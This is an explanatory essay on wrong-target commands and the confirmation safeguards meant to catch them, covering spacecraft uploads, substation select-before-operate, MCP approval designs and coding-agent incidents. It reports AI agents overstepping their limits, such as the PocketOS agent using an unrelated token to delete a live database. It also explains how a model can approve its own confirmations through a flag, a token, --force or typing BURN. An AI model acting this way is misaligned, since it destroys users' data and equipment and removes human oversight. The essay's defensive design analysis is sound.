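At the time of the preliminary report, the board planned to recommend more thorough pre-upload reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data, and checks of contingency modes for overheating. The final report made ten key recommendations, according to the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007). The same abstract calls the June upload a "routine memory load command". If the team also thought of it as routine, a rule for non-routine changes might not have caught it. Requiring the review for every direct write to memory would be safer. Software can enforce this rule on an agent quite easily, because the function name in the tool call shows what kind of write it is.

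### Phobos 1 and the missing character

Phobos 1, launched on 7 July 1988, was one of two Soviet probes sent to study Mars and its moon Phobos. On 29 August, according to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, controllers sent it an upload with a single-character error, which switched off the attitude control system. The probe could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. Nobody knew until 2 September, when the probe missed a scheduled communications session. The Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact* reported at the time that its antenna no longer pointed at Earth either. US experts hoped the wobbling probe might find the Sun again by itself, but it never did, and the mission formally ended on 3 November.

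Roald Sagdeev, head of the institute responsible for the probe, told the weekly *Moscow News* that a single missing character had caused the failure, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). He gave more detail in a newspaper interview that RISKS Digest (1988), an online forum on computer failures, reproduced from a wire report. Control of the probe was moving from Crimea to a new centre near Moscow, and the controllers had to prepare a message of 20 to 30 pages, in which one of them left out a letter. Sagdeev added that the changes would not have been necessary if the controller had still been working in Crimea.

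Other details are less certain. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission* describes the missing character as a digit rather than a letter. The claim that the error started a leftover test routine has better support. Donald Norman, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, quotes a 1989 report in *Science* that the omission triggered a test sequence in read-only memory, intended only for checking the spacecraft on the ground. RussianSpaceWeb attributes a fuller version to "some accounts", in which the command was meant to switch on a gamma-ray spectrometer and the engineers had run out of time to erase the test routine before launch.

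The skipped check is the least certain part of the story because accounts disagree about what went wrong. Sagdeev said the error went undetected because of a computer failure that he considered extremely unlikely. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the rules required testing the code on a ground prototype, but the prototype was not running when the team sent the upload. In a popular retelling, a technician knowingly broke the rules by transmitting while the computer that proofread commands was out of order. Sagdeev's remarks neither support nor rule out a deliberate violation. A transmitter that refuses any upload without a recent pass from the checker would have blocked the upload in both the RussianSpaceWeb account and the popular retelling. In Sagdeev's version, it would have helped only if the broken computer had failed to issue a pass.

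Norman blames the accident on bad design, whereas *Science* attributed it to "malignant bad luck". Engineers expect noise on a radio link and add error-detecting codes. Norman argues that typing errors are just as predictable, so a command language should be able to cope with them too. He also cautions that press reports of such accidents, including the one he quotes, are incomplete and often biased. When *Science* asked what had happened to the controller, the director of the plant that built the spacecraft replied that the man had found the error himself but had not been able to take part in later operations. Norman objects that blaming the controller leaves the error-prone design in place, much as US nuclear plants counselled their operators but did not fix bad labels.

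An error-detecting code can catch a typing error only if it covers the typing. If a ground computer calculates a checksum after the controller has typed the message, the checksum matches the faulty text, and the spacecraft receives the wrong command intact. The protection has to be in the commands themselves. If all valid commands have the same length, a missing character produces an invalid one. If every two valid commands differ in at least two places, changing one character can't turn one valid command into another.

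The same method works for device identifiers. If each valve number ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, the software can reject about nine in ten randomly guessed numbers before anything moves. A model that has learned the rule can calculate the right digit for an invented number, so the software also needs a list of the valves that exist. Neither check catches an agent that copies the number of the wrong valve.

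### Two rover drives planned by an AI model

Rover drivers cannot steer in real time, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars. They study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Then they send the whole route at once. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

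NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later on routes planned with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The model analysed high-resolution images from orbit and data on terrain slope, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous path with waypoints.

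Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of rover driving. The model assembled the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for an earlier pair of Mars rovers. People examined the commands before sending them to the rover.

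JPL ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before transmission. The stated purpose was to ensure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation, which the rover team uses every day, also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the way.

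Engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level photographs, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than the model had. JPL's announcement gives a slightly different impression, stating that the AI used the same imagery as human planners and planned the route without their input. Anthropic's account is more believable on this point because it is specific and unflattering to the company's own product.

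Unlike the verifier at LaSalle, the reviewers had their own source of information. The simulation could not replace the photographs because it can predict trouble only from terrain that somebody has put into it.

The rover's AutoNav system provides another check by steering around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how engineers reconstruct why AutoNav took one path rather than another. AutoNav cannot plan far ahead, but it responds to the actual terrain, so a slightly misplaced waypoint may only cause a detour. A valve has no comparable way to detect that a close command was meant for a different valve.

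Both drives succeeded, and Perseverance was still driving in October 2026, when it passed 45 kilometres in total and broke the distance record for another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Two drives are too few to give a failure rate, because even if half of all such drives failed, two in a row would succeed one time in four. The drives also tested the model, the simulation and the reviewers together. Judging the model alone would require knowing how the unedited routes would have turned out, probably over many more drives.

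### What the checking cost in time

Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how long the simulation and review took. Anthropic does give the engineers' estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. If this estimate covers the whole process, checks can take at most half as long as planning used to. If, hypothetically, planning a route takes four hours, including one hour of checks, Claude would have to cut the other three hours to one to halve the total without shortening the checks. Checks would then make up half of the remaining work, and people under time pressure would look there for the next saving.

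Waiting for human review does little harm on a rover mission, because the distance to Mars already forces the team to plan in batches. A single review covers hours of activity, such as the two and a half hours of driving on 10 December. But if an agent sends 2,000 separate commands a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 33 hours of work every day. A plant could copy the rover team's method by having the agent write out a complete sequence, simulating it and asking a person to approve it once. This works as long as the plant stays roughly the same between the approval and the last command. If a pump starts in the meantime, a step that was harmless in the simulation may now cause harm.

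### What a simulation has to contain

A rover drive is comparatively simple to simulate because its consequences appear within hours and the simulation can run to the end of the route. Simulation might well have missed the error on Mars Global Surveyor. In a simulation of the June upload and a normal week in orbit, the spacecraft would probably have worked normally. To reveal the danger, somebody would have had to turn a simulated array to its limit and force the simulated spacecraft into contingency mode. Comparing memory before and after the upload requires much less foresight because it shows every change, even if nobody has thought of how that change could do harm.

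On Phobos 1, the damage began at once, so even a short test could have shown the attitude control system switching off. But the test system would have needed the same leftover routine in its memory as the probe. A simulator built from a list of the functions intended for flight would not have contained that routine, and might have ignored the faulty command or rejected it as unknown.

Plant simulations and the dry runs that some device protocols offer to agents can be out of date in the same way. If an engineer builds a simulated plant from a gateway table with a shifted row, the command for valve 12 closes valve 12 in the simulation but valve 13 in the real plant.

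## Two-step commands in electrical substations, and what happens when one program sends both steps

In electrical substations, where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage, many circuit breakers open or close only after receiving two messages, one that selects the breaker and one that operates it. This scheme, called select-before-operate, catches several communication faults but not the choice of a wrong breaker. The operator at the screen is supposed to notice that mistake, but a program can send both messages without an operator.

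### Closing a breaker, message by message

IEC 61850 is an international standard for communication between substation equipment. Under it, a control-room program (the client) sends commands to an electronic controller (the device) that drives the breaker. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the documentation of one such program, a client cannot move a switch just by writing the desired position, as it can with a Modbus coil.

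ManualsLib's *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, a manual for an ABB protection relay, shows the exchange for a successful close command. For an invented breaker 7, it runs as follows:

1. The client sends a select message for breaker 7 with the position it wants, "closed".
2. The device reserves breaker 7 for this client and acknowledges the selection.
3. The client sends an operate message for the same breaker and position. If it arrives after a preset time limit, the reservation has lapsed and the device refuses.
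4. The device acknowledges the message and closes the breaker, which reports an in-between position and then "closed".
5. The device sends a final report, called command termination, and releases the reservation.

While breaker 7 is reserved, commands to it from other clients are refused, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. If an agent selects a breaker and then stalls, the control-room operator can't command that breaker until the reservation expires.

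This is the enhanced form of the scheme. In the normal form, the select message does not contain the position, and the device sends no final report. According to NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013), including the position in the select message lets the device refuse the selection straight away if an interlock forbids opening the breaker. The message also contains a time, so the device can reject a request that is too old.

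The standard calls the enhanced form "enhanced security", but the term has nothing to do with cyber security. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" as a better name. It also explains why the final report may come well after the movement. Some breakers use a spring to power their next operation, and the spring must be recharged after the breaker opens. The new position appears at once, but the device doesn't send the final report or accept a new command until the spring is ready. An agent that opened the wrong breaker of this type could not close it again immediately.

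### What the second message catches

IEC 61850 also allows direct control, which needs only one operate message. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* lists five options. One is "status only", for equipment that clients can read but not operate. The other four combine either direct control or select-before-operate with either the normal or the enhanced form. Direct control can therefore also end with a final report, but it lacks the reservation and the comparison between two messages.

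| Fault | Select-before-operate | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A transmission error changes the breaker number in one message | The device refuses because the two messages do not match | The wrong breaker moves, if the error gets past the checksum |
| Two clients command the same breaker at once | The device refuses the client without the reservation | The commands can conflict |
| The operate message arrives late | The device refuses because the selection has expired | The breaker moves late, unless the device checks the time |
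| The client names the wrong breaker in every message | The wrong breaker moves | The wrong breaker moves |

DNP3, another utility protocol, has the same scheme and gives a code for each refusal. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server DNP Master Ethernet Driver* lists codes for an expired selection, an operate message without a matching selection, a value outside the permitted range and equipment switched to local control. None of the codes means "wrong breaker", because the device has no information about which breaker the client should have chosen. The driver uses direct operation by default, so an engineer has to turn the two-step scheme on.

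In Software Toolbox's list of codes, code 0 means only that the device has started the request or put it in a queue. Software Toolbox still treats the confirmation after the second step as proof that the intended operation succeeded. A device can also accurately report success after moving the wrong breaker, just as a Modbus device echoes a write to the wrong coil.

### Where the operator looks at the target

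The use of two messages suggests that a person acts between them. The operator clicks on a breaker in the diagram, the device confirms the selection, and the operator sees which breaker is selected before clicking "close". An operator who wanted breaker 7 but sees breaker 8 selected can still cancel.

Control-room software often requires confirmation before it sends either protocol message. In *Supervisory Control*, Ahmad (2026) describes a power plant operator who picks a breaker on the screen and then confirms the choice in a small window. The software should also check that the operator has authority over the breaker and that no other console is operating it, and block the command during maintenance. Schneider Electric's *Action Requests that Require Confirmation* shows that engineers can switch on a similar window for chosen actions in the company's control-room program. This confirmation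 is separate from the select and execute messages. According to Schneider Electric's *Configure the Common IEC 60870-5 Point Control Properties*, which covers a third utility protocol, the program automatically sends the select message and then, once the equipment confirms, the execute message.

So even in ordinary use, there may be no human check between the two messages. The operator checks the target in the display software, and the device cannot detect whether that check took place.

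A script can skip the display. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3.selectOperateBinary* documents a function that performs both steps in one call, and its first example switches on three outputs at once. In Beckhoff's *Client*, a sample program for industrial controllers, an option called "Select&Operate" starts the second step as soon as the first succeeds. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), a command called "Select" in one of its drivers also operates the equipment, and engineers who only want to select have to use "SelectOnly". Anyone who gives an agent separate tools for selecting and operating should test that the select tool doesn't also operate the equipment.

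These functions work well when an engineer has written the target into the script and tested it. An agent instead fills in the target on each call. If it writes 8 instead of 7, the function puts 8 into both messages and sends them within milliseconds. The messages follow every rule of the protocol, but no person has checked the number against the job.

An engineer could restore the pause by having the agent wait for a person after the selection, but the selection may expire before the person answers. AVEVA's driver also delays its regular readings from the unit while a selection is pending, so the person would be deciding on older data. It is better for the agent to ask first, with the breaker's name, location and present load on the screen, and to send both messages after the person approves.

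### How a wrong switch does damage

Opening the wrong breaker usually cuts off some customers until somebody closes it. Other switching errors do permanent damage. An isolator, a switch that separates equipment for maintenance, is not built to interrupt a large current, and opening one under load can draw an electric arc that melts its contacts. Closing a breaker between a generator and a grid that are out of step jolts the generator's rotor and can damage its shaft and windings. Closing a breaker onto a line under repair can kill the crew if they have not yet connected the line to earth, and causes a short circuit if they have.

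Interlocks block some of these combinations, and a synchronism check compares the voltages on both sides of a breaker before it closes. But an IEC 61850 command has a "Check" field in which the client specifies the checks that the device should perform. According to Inductive Automation's documentation for *system.iec61850.select*, this value can influence both the interlocking and the synchronism check. If the agent's tool includes "Check" among its arguments, the model's output can affect which checks the device runs on the command. The server should set the field itself and leave it out of the tool.

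A physical key in the substation yard gives stronger protection. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, tested a device whose input was connected to such a key. When the key was turned, the device refused every command sent over the network, whether from an operator or an automatic controller. Only a person at the equipment could still operate it, and an AI agent could not turn the key back with a tool call.

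### Relays that trip breakers without asking anyone

Protective relays are the best argument against requiring a human pause, because they open breakers without human involvement and power grids could not run safely without them. A line differential relay, the type in the ABB manual, compares the current entering a power line with the current leaving it. On a healthy line, the two nearly match. If 1,000 amperes enter and only 200 leave (invented figures), the rest is escaping through a fault, and the relay orders the breaker to open within a few hundredths of a second. An operator could not approve the command that quickly, and the fault would burn the line during the delay.

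Engineers let protective relays open breakers without human confirmation partly because a relay's logic is fixed and they test it with artificial currents before it goes into service. A relay also has few outputs, each wired to particular breakers, so it never has to look up a target. It acts on measurements from the line it protects. Opening a breaker is normally safer than leaving it closed, because it removes energy from the fault. But in the North American blackout of August 2003, relays that reacted to overloaded lines as if they had faults helped to spread the outage.

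Automation in substations goes beyond relays. Corna and Oliveira, who work for a relay manufacturer, describe controllers that open or close breakers without an operator, for example to restore supply after a fault. Closing a breaker puts energy back into the network, so operation without a person isn't strictly limited to actions that move towards a safe state. Like relays, these controllers follow logic that engineers configured beforehand. People check the target when they set up and test the system, not each time a breaker moves.

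An agent with a tool that can operate any breaker meets none of the four conditions. Its choices can vary between runs and change when the model is updated. It can reach many breakers, and it gets the target from text or a registry rather than from a wire. It can also close breakers as well as open them.

Engineers can supply most of the missing conditions. They can restrict the tool to one line, allow only opening, and require a matching measurement from that line before the command goes out. Fixed logic is harder to supply, because a model is useful mainly for situations that nobody has programmed. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent choose among a few switching sequences that engineers have already tested. It might still choose the wrong one, but it could not make up a breaker number. An agent could also draft new control logic for engineers to test before installing it, as they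 do with relay logic.

IEC 61850 has a way to mark automatic commands. Each command contains an origin category, with separate values for an operator and an automatic function at each level of control. But the client fills in this field, and an agent that works through an operator's program may appear as the operator. In Corna and Oliveira's tests, the device accepted or refused commands according to the level they came from, and treated the operator and the automatic controller at each level alike. The field is more useful for investigating an accident, provided the client filled it in correctly. Corna and Oliveira point out that Modbus and DNP3 do not identify the source of a command.

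### Confirmations that a model can give itself

Developers of MCP servers use a similar two-step pattern. The agent's first call produces a request for confirmation, and a second call carries out the action. As with breakers, one program can send both messages without a person seeing either.

The simplest version uses an extra argument. openapi-mcp's *Safety Features* describes a server that turns web services into tools for agents. By default, the server holds back any call that could change something and replies that confirmation is required. The client then repeats the call with the argument `__confirmed` set to true. According to the documentation, the agent should show the message to the user and continue only after explicit approval, but the server receives only the word "true", which the model can write without asking the user.

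The confirmation step in openapi-mcp is weaker than select-before-operate in one respect. A breaker's controller stores the selection and compares the operate message with it, but the openapi-mcp documentation describes no such link between the two calls. A model with prior information about the confirmation argument could apparently include it in the first call. Even a person who sees the confirmation message may not learn much from it, because the example, "This action is irreversible. Proceed?", does not identify the service that the agent is about to delete.

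A token closes some of these gaps. Zscaler's *Write Operations* describes a server through which agents can change a company's network security settings. If an agent tries to delete something and its client cannot show prompts, the server returns a signed token and a warning that names the operation and the target. The agent is supposed to show the warning to a person and repeat the call with the token after approval. The token works once and expires after 300 seconds by default. It is valid only for the same tool and arguments, so an agent that gets approval to delete item 123 cannot use it to delete item 124.

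These protections resemble those of select-before-operate and have the same gap. The token passes through the model, so the model can return it immediately without showing anything to anyone. Zscaler warns that an agent hijacked by an attacker's text can do this in the same turn. An agent that is mistaken about the target could do it too. Zscaler also explains how an automated pipeline can read the token and send it back with a few lines of code, which is another form of the "Select&Operate" option.

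### Which designs put the request in front of a person

Zscaler prefers to ask the user through a prompt that bypasses the model. It uses *elicitation*, MCP's way of requesting user input during a call. The client program displays the item's name and two choices, delete and cancel. Any response other than "delete", or a lost connection, stops the operation. The client fills in the part of the message that contains the answer, so the model cannot approve a deletion it requested.

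Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to show which server sent a request and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. But developers choose the form of the interaction, and the server cannot observe what happened on the user's side. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes a client library that passes such requests to a function the developer registered, then repeats the original call automatically. That function might open a window or just return "accept".

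Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. According to its documentation, a hook can answer an elicitation request (a server's request for user input) on the user's behalf. No window appears, and the server receives an ordinary "accept". Another kind of hook can change the user's answer afterwards, and Anthropic cautions that a carelessly written one can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Hooks are useful for questions that always have the same answer, such as a project code. If the request is to confirm a breaker operation, a hook that answers it would remove the only human check, and the server would receive no sign of this.

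Claude Code also has a stricter setting that lets a server mark a tool as requiring user interaction. A hook then cannot skip that tool's approval prompt. Anthropic's reason is that Claude Code can't confirm that the hook collected the interaction the tool needs. The mark is specific to Anthropic's software, so a server that relies on it also has to control which clients may connect.

A server can get better evidence of approval by running the approval page itself. In MCP's URL mode, the client asks the user to open a web page and complete the step there, outside the client. An "accept" from the client means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server checks for itself whether the step was completed. If a Claude Code hook returns "accept", the page never opens and the server still has no approval. URL mode is meant for logins, payments and other sensitive operations, but a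 substation operator could use it for switching. The page would show the breaker's details and require a personal login.

| Design | Who supplies the approval | How it can happen without a person |
|---|---|---|
| `__confirmed` argument | The model | The model sets it to true |
| Signed token | The server issues it and the model returns it | The model or a script returns it at once |
| Prompt in the client | The client | A hook or another program answers |
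| Approval page run by the server | The person, on the page | An agent uses the person's logged-in browser |

The `__confirmed` argument, the token and the ordinary prompt therefore do not guarantee that a person saw the request, although the prompt does guarantee that the approval did not come from the model's own arguments. The approval page comes closest to guaranteeing that a person saw the request, provided the agent cannot access the login. Some agents can operate a web browser, so the login should require something they cannot reach, such as a hardware key the operator carries.

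Even then, the server can confirm only that someone pressed the button, not that they read the page. The page should also show the original switching order from the utility's own records. If the order was for breaker 7 and the agent has picked breaker 8, an operator who sees only "Close breaker 8?" has no reason to object.

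## Coding agents: a deleted database that came back and devices that may not

Substation software often prompts operators to confirm a command on screen, but a program that bypasses the screen gets no prompt. Railway, which hosts databases for other companies, had the same gap until April 2026. Customers who deleted a storage volume on its website had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the volume was deleted immediately. On 24 April, a coding agent sent that request for the wrong volume and erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms.

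Railway recovered the data because a copy had survived. Coding agents now also write to circuit boards and disks, where the same mistake may leave no copy, or may change something that a copy cannot restore.

### One call and nine seconds

PocketOS' founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Events went in this order:

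1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into login credentials that did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It needed an access token for Railway and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains.
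4. It sent Railway one web request, containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The backups that PocketOS could see were stored in the same volume and disappeared with it.

This was a wrong-target write. The request was correctly formed and the token was valid, so the server accepted it. The volume's identifier began with "3d2c42fb", and an agent or a person would have to look it up to know whether the volume held test data or a company's bookings.

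Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the one the agent used covered the whole account, and the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works, but Crane also objects to what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live web domains, as seems likely, an agent with a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. It could not have done so with a token that only allowed changes to domains.

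### How much of the data came back

Early reports described a permanent loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the data irretrievable, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) reported a partial backup with significant gaps. Both followed Crane's post, which was accurate when he wrote it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether any data was recoverable. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

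On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The recovery is well supported, because Crane had good reason to contradict Railway if it had failed. But there is only Railway's word that it was complete, because Crane did not say in his message how much was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still lists "significant data loss".

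Railway probably restored the database from its off-site disaster backups, though Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy it used. He writes that the company keeps these backups for all customers, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. The agent's token gave it access to the whole PocketOS account but not to Railway's disaster backups.

Another customer had made the same mistake eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a user found two volumes attached at the same place, deleted one with `volumeDelete` and then realised it held the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread doesn't mention a later recovery. Perhaps no usable copy existed, or perhaps nobody searched as hard as they did for PocketOS, whose founder had complained in public. Data that a support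 desk calls permanently deleted may therefore be recoverable if somebody searches hard enough, unlike a burnt fuse, which can't be restored.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that programs request. Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes, so this delay would have saved his database. The delay wouldn't help with an error that stays hidden for five months, like the one on Mars Global Surveyor.

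Recovery from other deletions has also depended on copies. Fortune (2026) describes an engineer whose agent erased a live website's database because a setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to misidentify which parts were duplicates. Amazon's cloud support helped him restore it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server that wiped a finished season and months of work, which may not have been recovered.

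### The agent's written explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence of how the agent failed.

It is better to treat the agent's explanation as generated text. The model wrote it from its context, which included the rules, the commands it had run and a question about the disaster. "I guessed instead of verifying" plausibly connects these, and the model could have written it regardless of what led to the call.

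Investigators can check some of the statements against the session log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the call, but no log can confirm that it guessed about staging. Such a guess is plausible, because an agent repairing a test environment has little reason to delete a live database. But the agent may equally have produced the call without assuming anything about environments. A server that blocks staging jobs from deleting live volumes would stop the call either way, so engineers can fix the fault without knowing which happened.

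The rules existed independently of the agent's answer. According to Crane, both Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's rules restricted destructive commands. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service that receives the call has to enforce the restrictions.

### How the same error reaches a device

*Firmware* is the software stored inside a device. Engineers used to build it, load it onto a circuit board (called flashing) and watch what the board did as separate manual steps. Espressif (2026), whose ESP32 chips are common in smart-home products and hobby projects, now offers an MCP server that lets an assistant build the firmware, list the connected boards and flash one of them. An agent with such a tool can pick the wrong target in several ways.

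Port names are one source of error. Linux typically names boards in the order they are connected, starting with `ttyACM0` and then `ttyACM1`, so a name does not identify a particular board. Espressif's *Advanced Options*, part of the manual for its flashing program esptool, warns that one kind of reset can turn `ttyACM0` into `ttyACM1`. If a command names no port, esptool tries each in turn until it finds an Espressif device, according to Espressif's *Basic Options*, so it can pick the wrong board when two are connected. An MCP server by Malloy lists simulated boards alongside real ones, so an agent could flash a real board while believing it was simulated.

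Disks have the same problem. Linux names them `sda`, `sdb` and so on in the order it finds them, and the order can change after a restart. An agent that remembers a USB stick as `sdb` may later write a system image over a data disk. Linux also provides longer names, built from each disk's model and serial number, that stay the same after a restart.

Firmware meant for a similar model is harder to catch. Espressif's *Basic Commands* explains that, before writing, esptool compares the chip type in the firmware file with the connected chip and stops if they differ. It does not check the rest of the board, where the same chip pin may control a light on one model and a motor on another. In *Plugging Things In to See What Happens*, Christian (2026) describes losing about 90 minutes while trying to revive an e-reader with an AI agent, because he had misidentified the model and the agent did not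 notice. The two models had the same processor on different boards.

A write can also hit the boot loader, the small program that starts a device and loads everything else. Its address varies even among one manufacturer's chips. *Advanced Commands*, another part of the esptool manual, lists it as 0x1000 on the original ESP32, 0x2000 on the ESP32-P4 and 0x0 by default on others. An agent that reuses an address from another project can leave a board unable to start.

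Writing to the wrong target matters most when the write burns one-time fuses. Espressif's manual for *espefuse*, the program that burns them, warns that users can permanently brick a chip.

### Two boards that swap names

Suppose an engineer has two identical ESP32 boards plugged into one computer. Board A is a test sensor that needs new firmware, and board B controls a small heater. The agent lists the ports and notes that board A is on `ttyACM0`. Then the USB hub briefly loses power, both boards restart, and board B reconnects first. (The boards and addresses are invented.)

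| Board | Port before the restart | Port after the restart | Built-in address ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, test sensor | `ttyACM0` | `ttyACM1` | 3A |
| B, heater control | `ttyACM1` | `ttyACM0` | 7F |

The agent flashes the sensor firmware to `ttyACM0`, which is board B. The chip check passes because the chips are identical. esptool then compares a checksum of the board's memory with the file's, and that check passes too because the data arrived intact. The agent reports success. Board A still has its old firmware, and board B has lost the program that controlled the heater. If the sensor firmware turns on pin 5 for a status light and pin 5 on board B switches the heater, the heater comes on with no program to switch it off, and only a separate thermal cut-out would prevent damage.

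Every Espressif chip has a unique MAC address burned into its fuses at the factory, which the esptool command `read-mac` returns. If the agent's software reads the address on `ttyACM0` before writing, it gets 7F instead of 3A and stops. It can then search the other ports for 3A and find board A on `ttyACM1`.

Reading the MAC address has to come immediately before the write, because esptool resets the chip after each command by default, and each reset can change the port names. Engineers should therefore put both steps into one tool that takes the MAC address as its argument and finds the port itself, so that the model never handles a port name. Esptool can also select a port by its USB serial number. This works well if the USB connection is built into the chip, but with a separate USB adapter, the serial number may identify the adapter, which someone could have moved to another board.

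None of this helps if the engineer's list has the wrong address for board A. Printing each board's MAC address on its label would let people check the list against the hardware.

### From reflashing to replacement

How much a wrong flash costs depends on which part of the device it reaches.

| What the wrong write changes | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| The program, with the old version on file | Flashing the old version again, in a few minutes |
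| Calibration or other stored data, with no copy | Measuring or entering the data again, if that is possible |
| The boot loader, on a chip with a second loader in read-only memory | Connecting a cable and flashing again |
| The boot loader, on a device without a second loader | Opening the device and attaching a programmer to its memory chip, or replacing the board |
| A one-time fuse | Replacing the chip or board, if the setting matters |
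| The heater or motor that the board controls | Repairing or replacing the machine |

Espressif's chips normally fall into the third row after a boot loader error, because they have a second loader in memory that no command can overwrite. But with Secure Boot, a security feature that makes a chip accept only signed software, a wrong boot loader can brick the device. The same write may therefore take a few minutes to fix on a prototype but ruin the board in a finished product.

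An agent can move an error from the second row to the first by copying the board's memory beforehand. The `read-flash` command saves the entire memory to a file. Reading 4 megabytes over a serial cable takes about six minutes at esptool's default speed. Many boards support eight times that speed, which cuts the time to less than a minute. The file should go somewhere the agent cannot delete it, since PocketOS kept its usual backups in the volume that the agent erased.

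### Safeguards that an agent can switch off

Esptool blocks attempts to flash firmware for the wrong chip. If Secure Boot is active, it also blocks attempts to overwrite the boot loader or erase the memory. Adding `--force` overrides all of these checks. An agent that gets an error message may well try again with `--force`, much as the PocketOS agent searched for a token when it lacked one. Engineers should leave the option out of the tool they give an agent, just as they should leave the field that affects a breaker's checks out of a substation tool.

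Before burning any fuses, the program pauses for a human. It lists the planned changes, warns that the operation is irreversible and waits for the user to type BURN. According to Espressif's *Burn eFuse*, the option `--do-not-confirm` removes this step. An agent at a terminal can also type BURN itself. In his post, Crane asks cloud providers for confirmations that an agent cannot complete. His first example is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as a person. He also suggests approval by text message, which is better as long as the agent cannot read the messages.

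The program reads the fuses back after burning them, but the values match even if it burned the wrong board, just as a Modbus coil can read back correctly on the wrong device. The program also has a virtual mode that burns simulated fuses in a file. A trial run in this mode can reveal a wrong fuse or value before any damage, but it can't reveal a wrong board because no board is involved.

On an older hard disk, deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it, and recovery software can often find the contents until something overwrites them. With a solid-state drive, the operating system tells the drive which blocks it no longer needs, and the drive may then erase them in the background, after which software can't recover them. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a log in which a coding agent's command to delete three project folders mistakenly ended with `~/`, the user's home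 folder. The command deleted most of the contents of a Mac. The logged command is solid evidence of the mistake, whatever the agent wrote about it afterwards. Current Macs have solid-state drives, so the user's best hope of recovering the files would have been a backup.

### Machines that agents left broken

The best-known early case dates from 2024, when Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent he had built on an Anthropic model to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it. By his account, the agent did so, then started upgrading the system, including the core of Linux, and edited the boot loader settings, after which the computer no longer started. The agent had the right machine but, like the PocketOS agent, went beyond its task. A bad boot setting can normally be repaired by starting the computer from a USB stick, but someone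 has to be there to plug it in. The model is more than two years old, so the case is weak evidence about how often current agents do this.

onlydole (2026), in *I let AI fix my printer*, describes a clearer wrong-target write. The printer refused to print because it wanted new toner. Claude solved the problem within four minutes by changing a setting on the printer's web page. It then tried to reset the toner counter as well. It found several settings that it could write to over the network, did not know what they controlled, and set them all to zero. They included the network settings. The printer restarted and dropped off the Wi-Fi, and its owner had to enter the password by hand on the printer's small screen.

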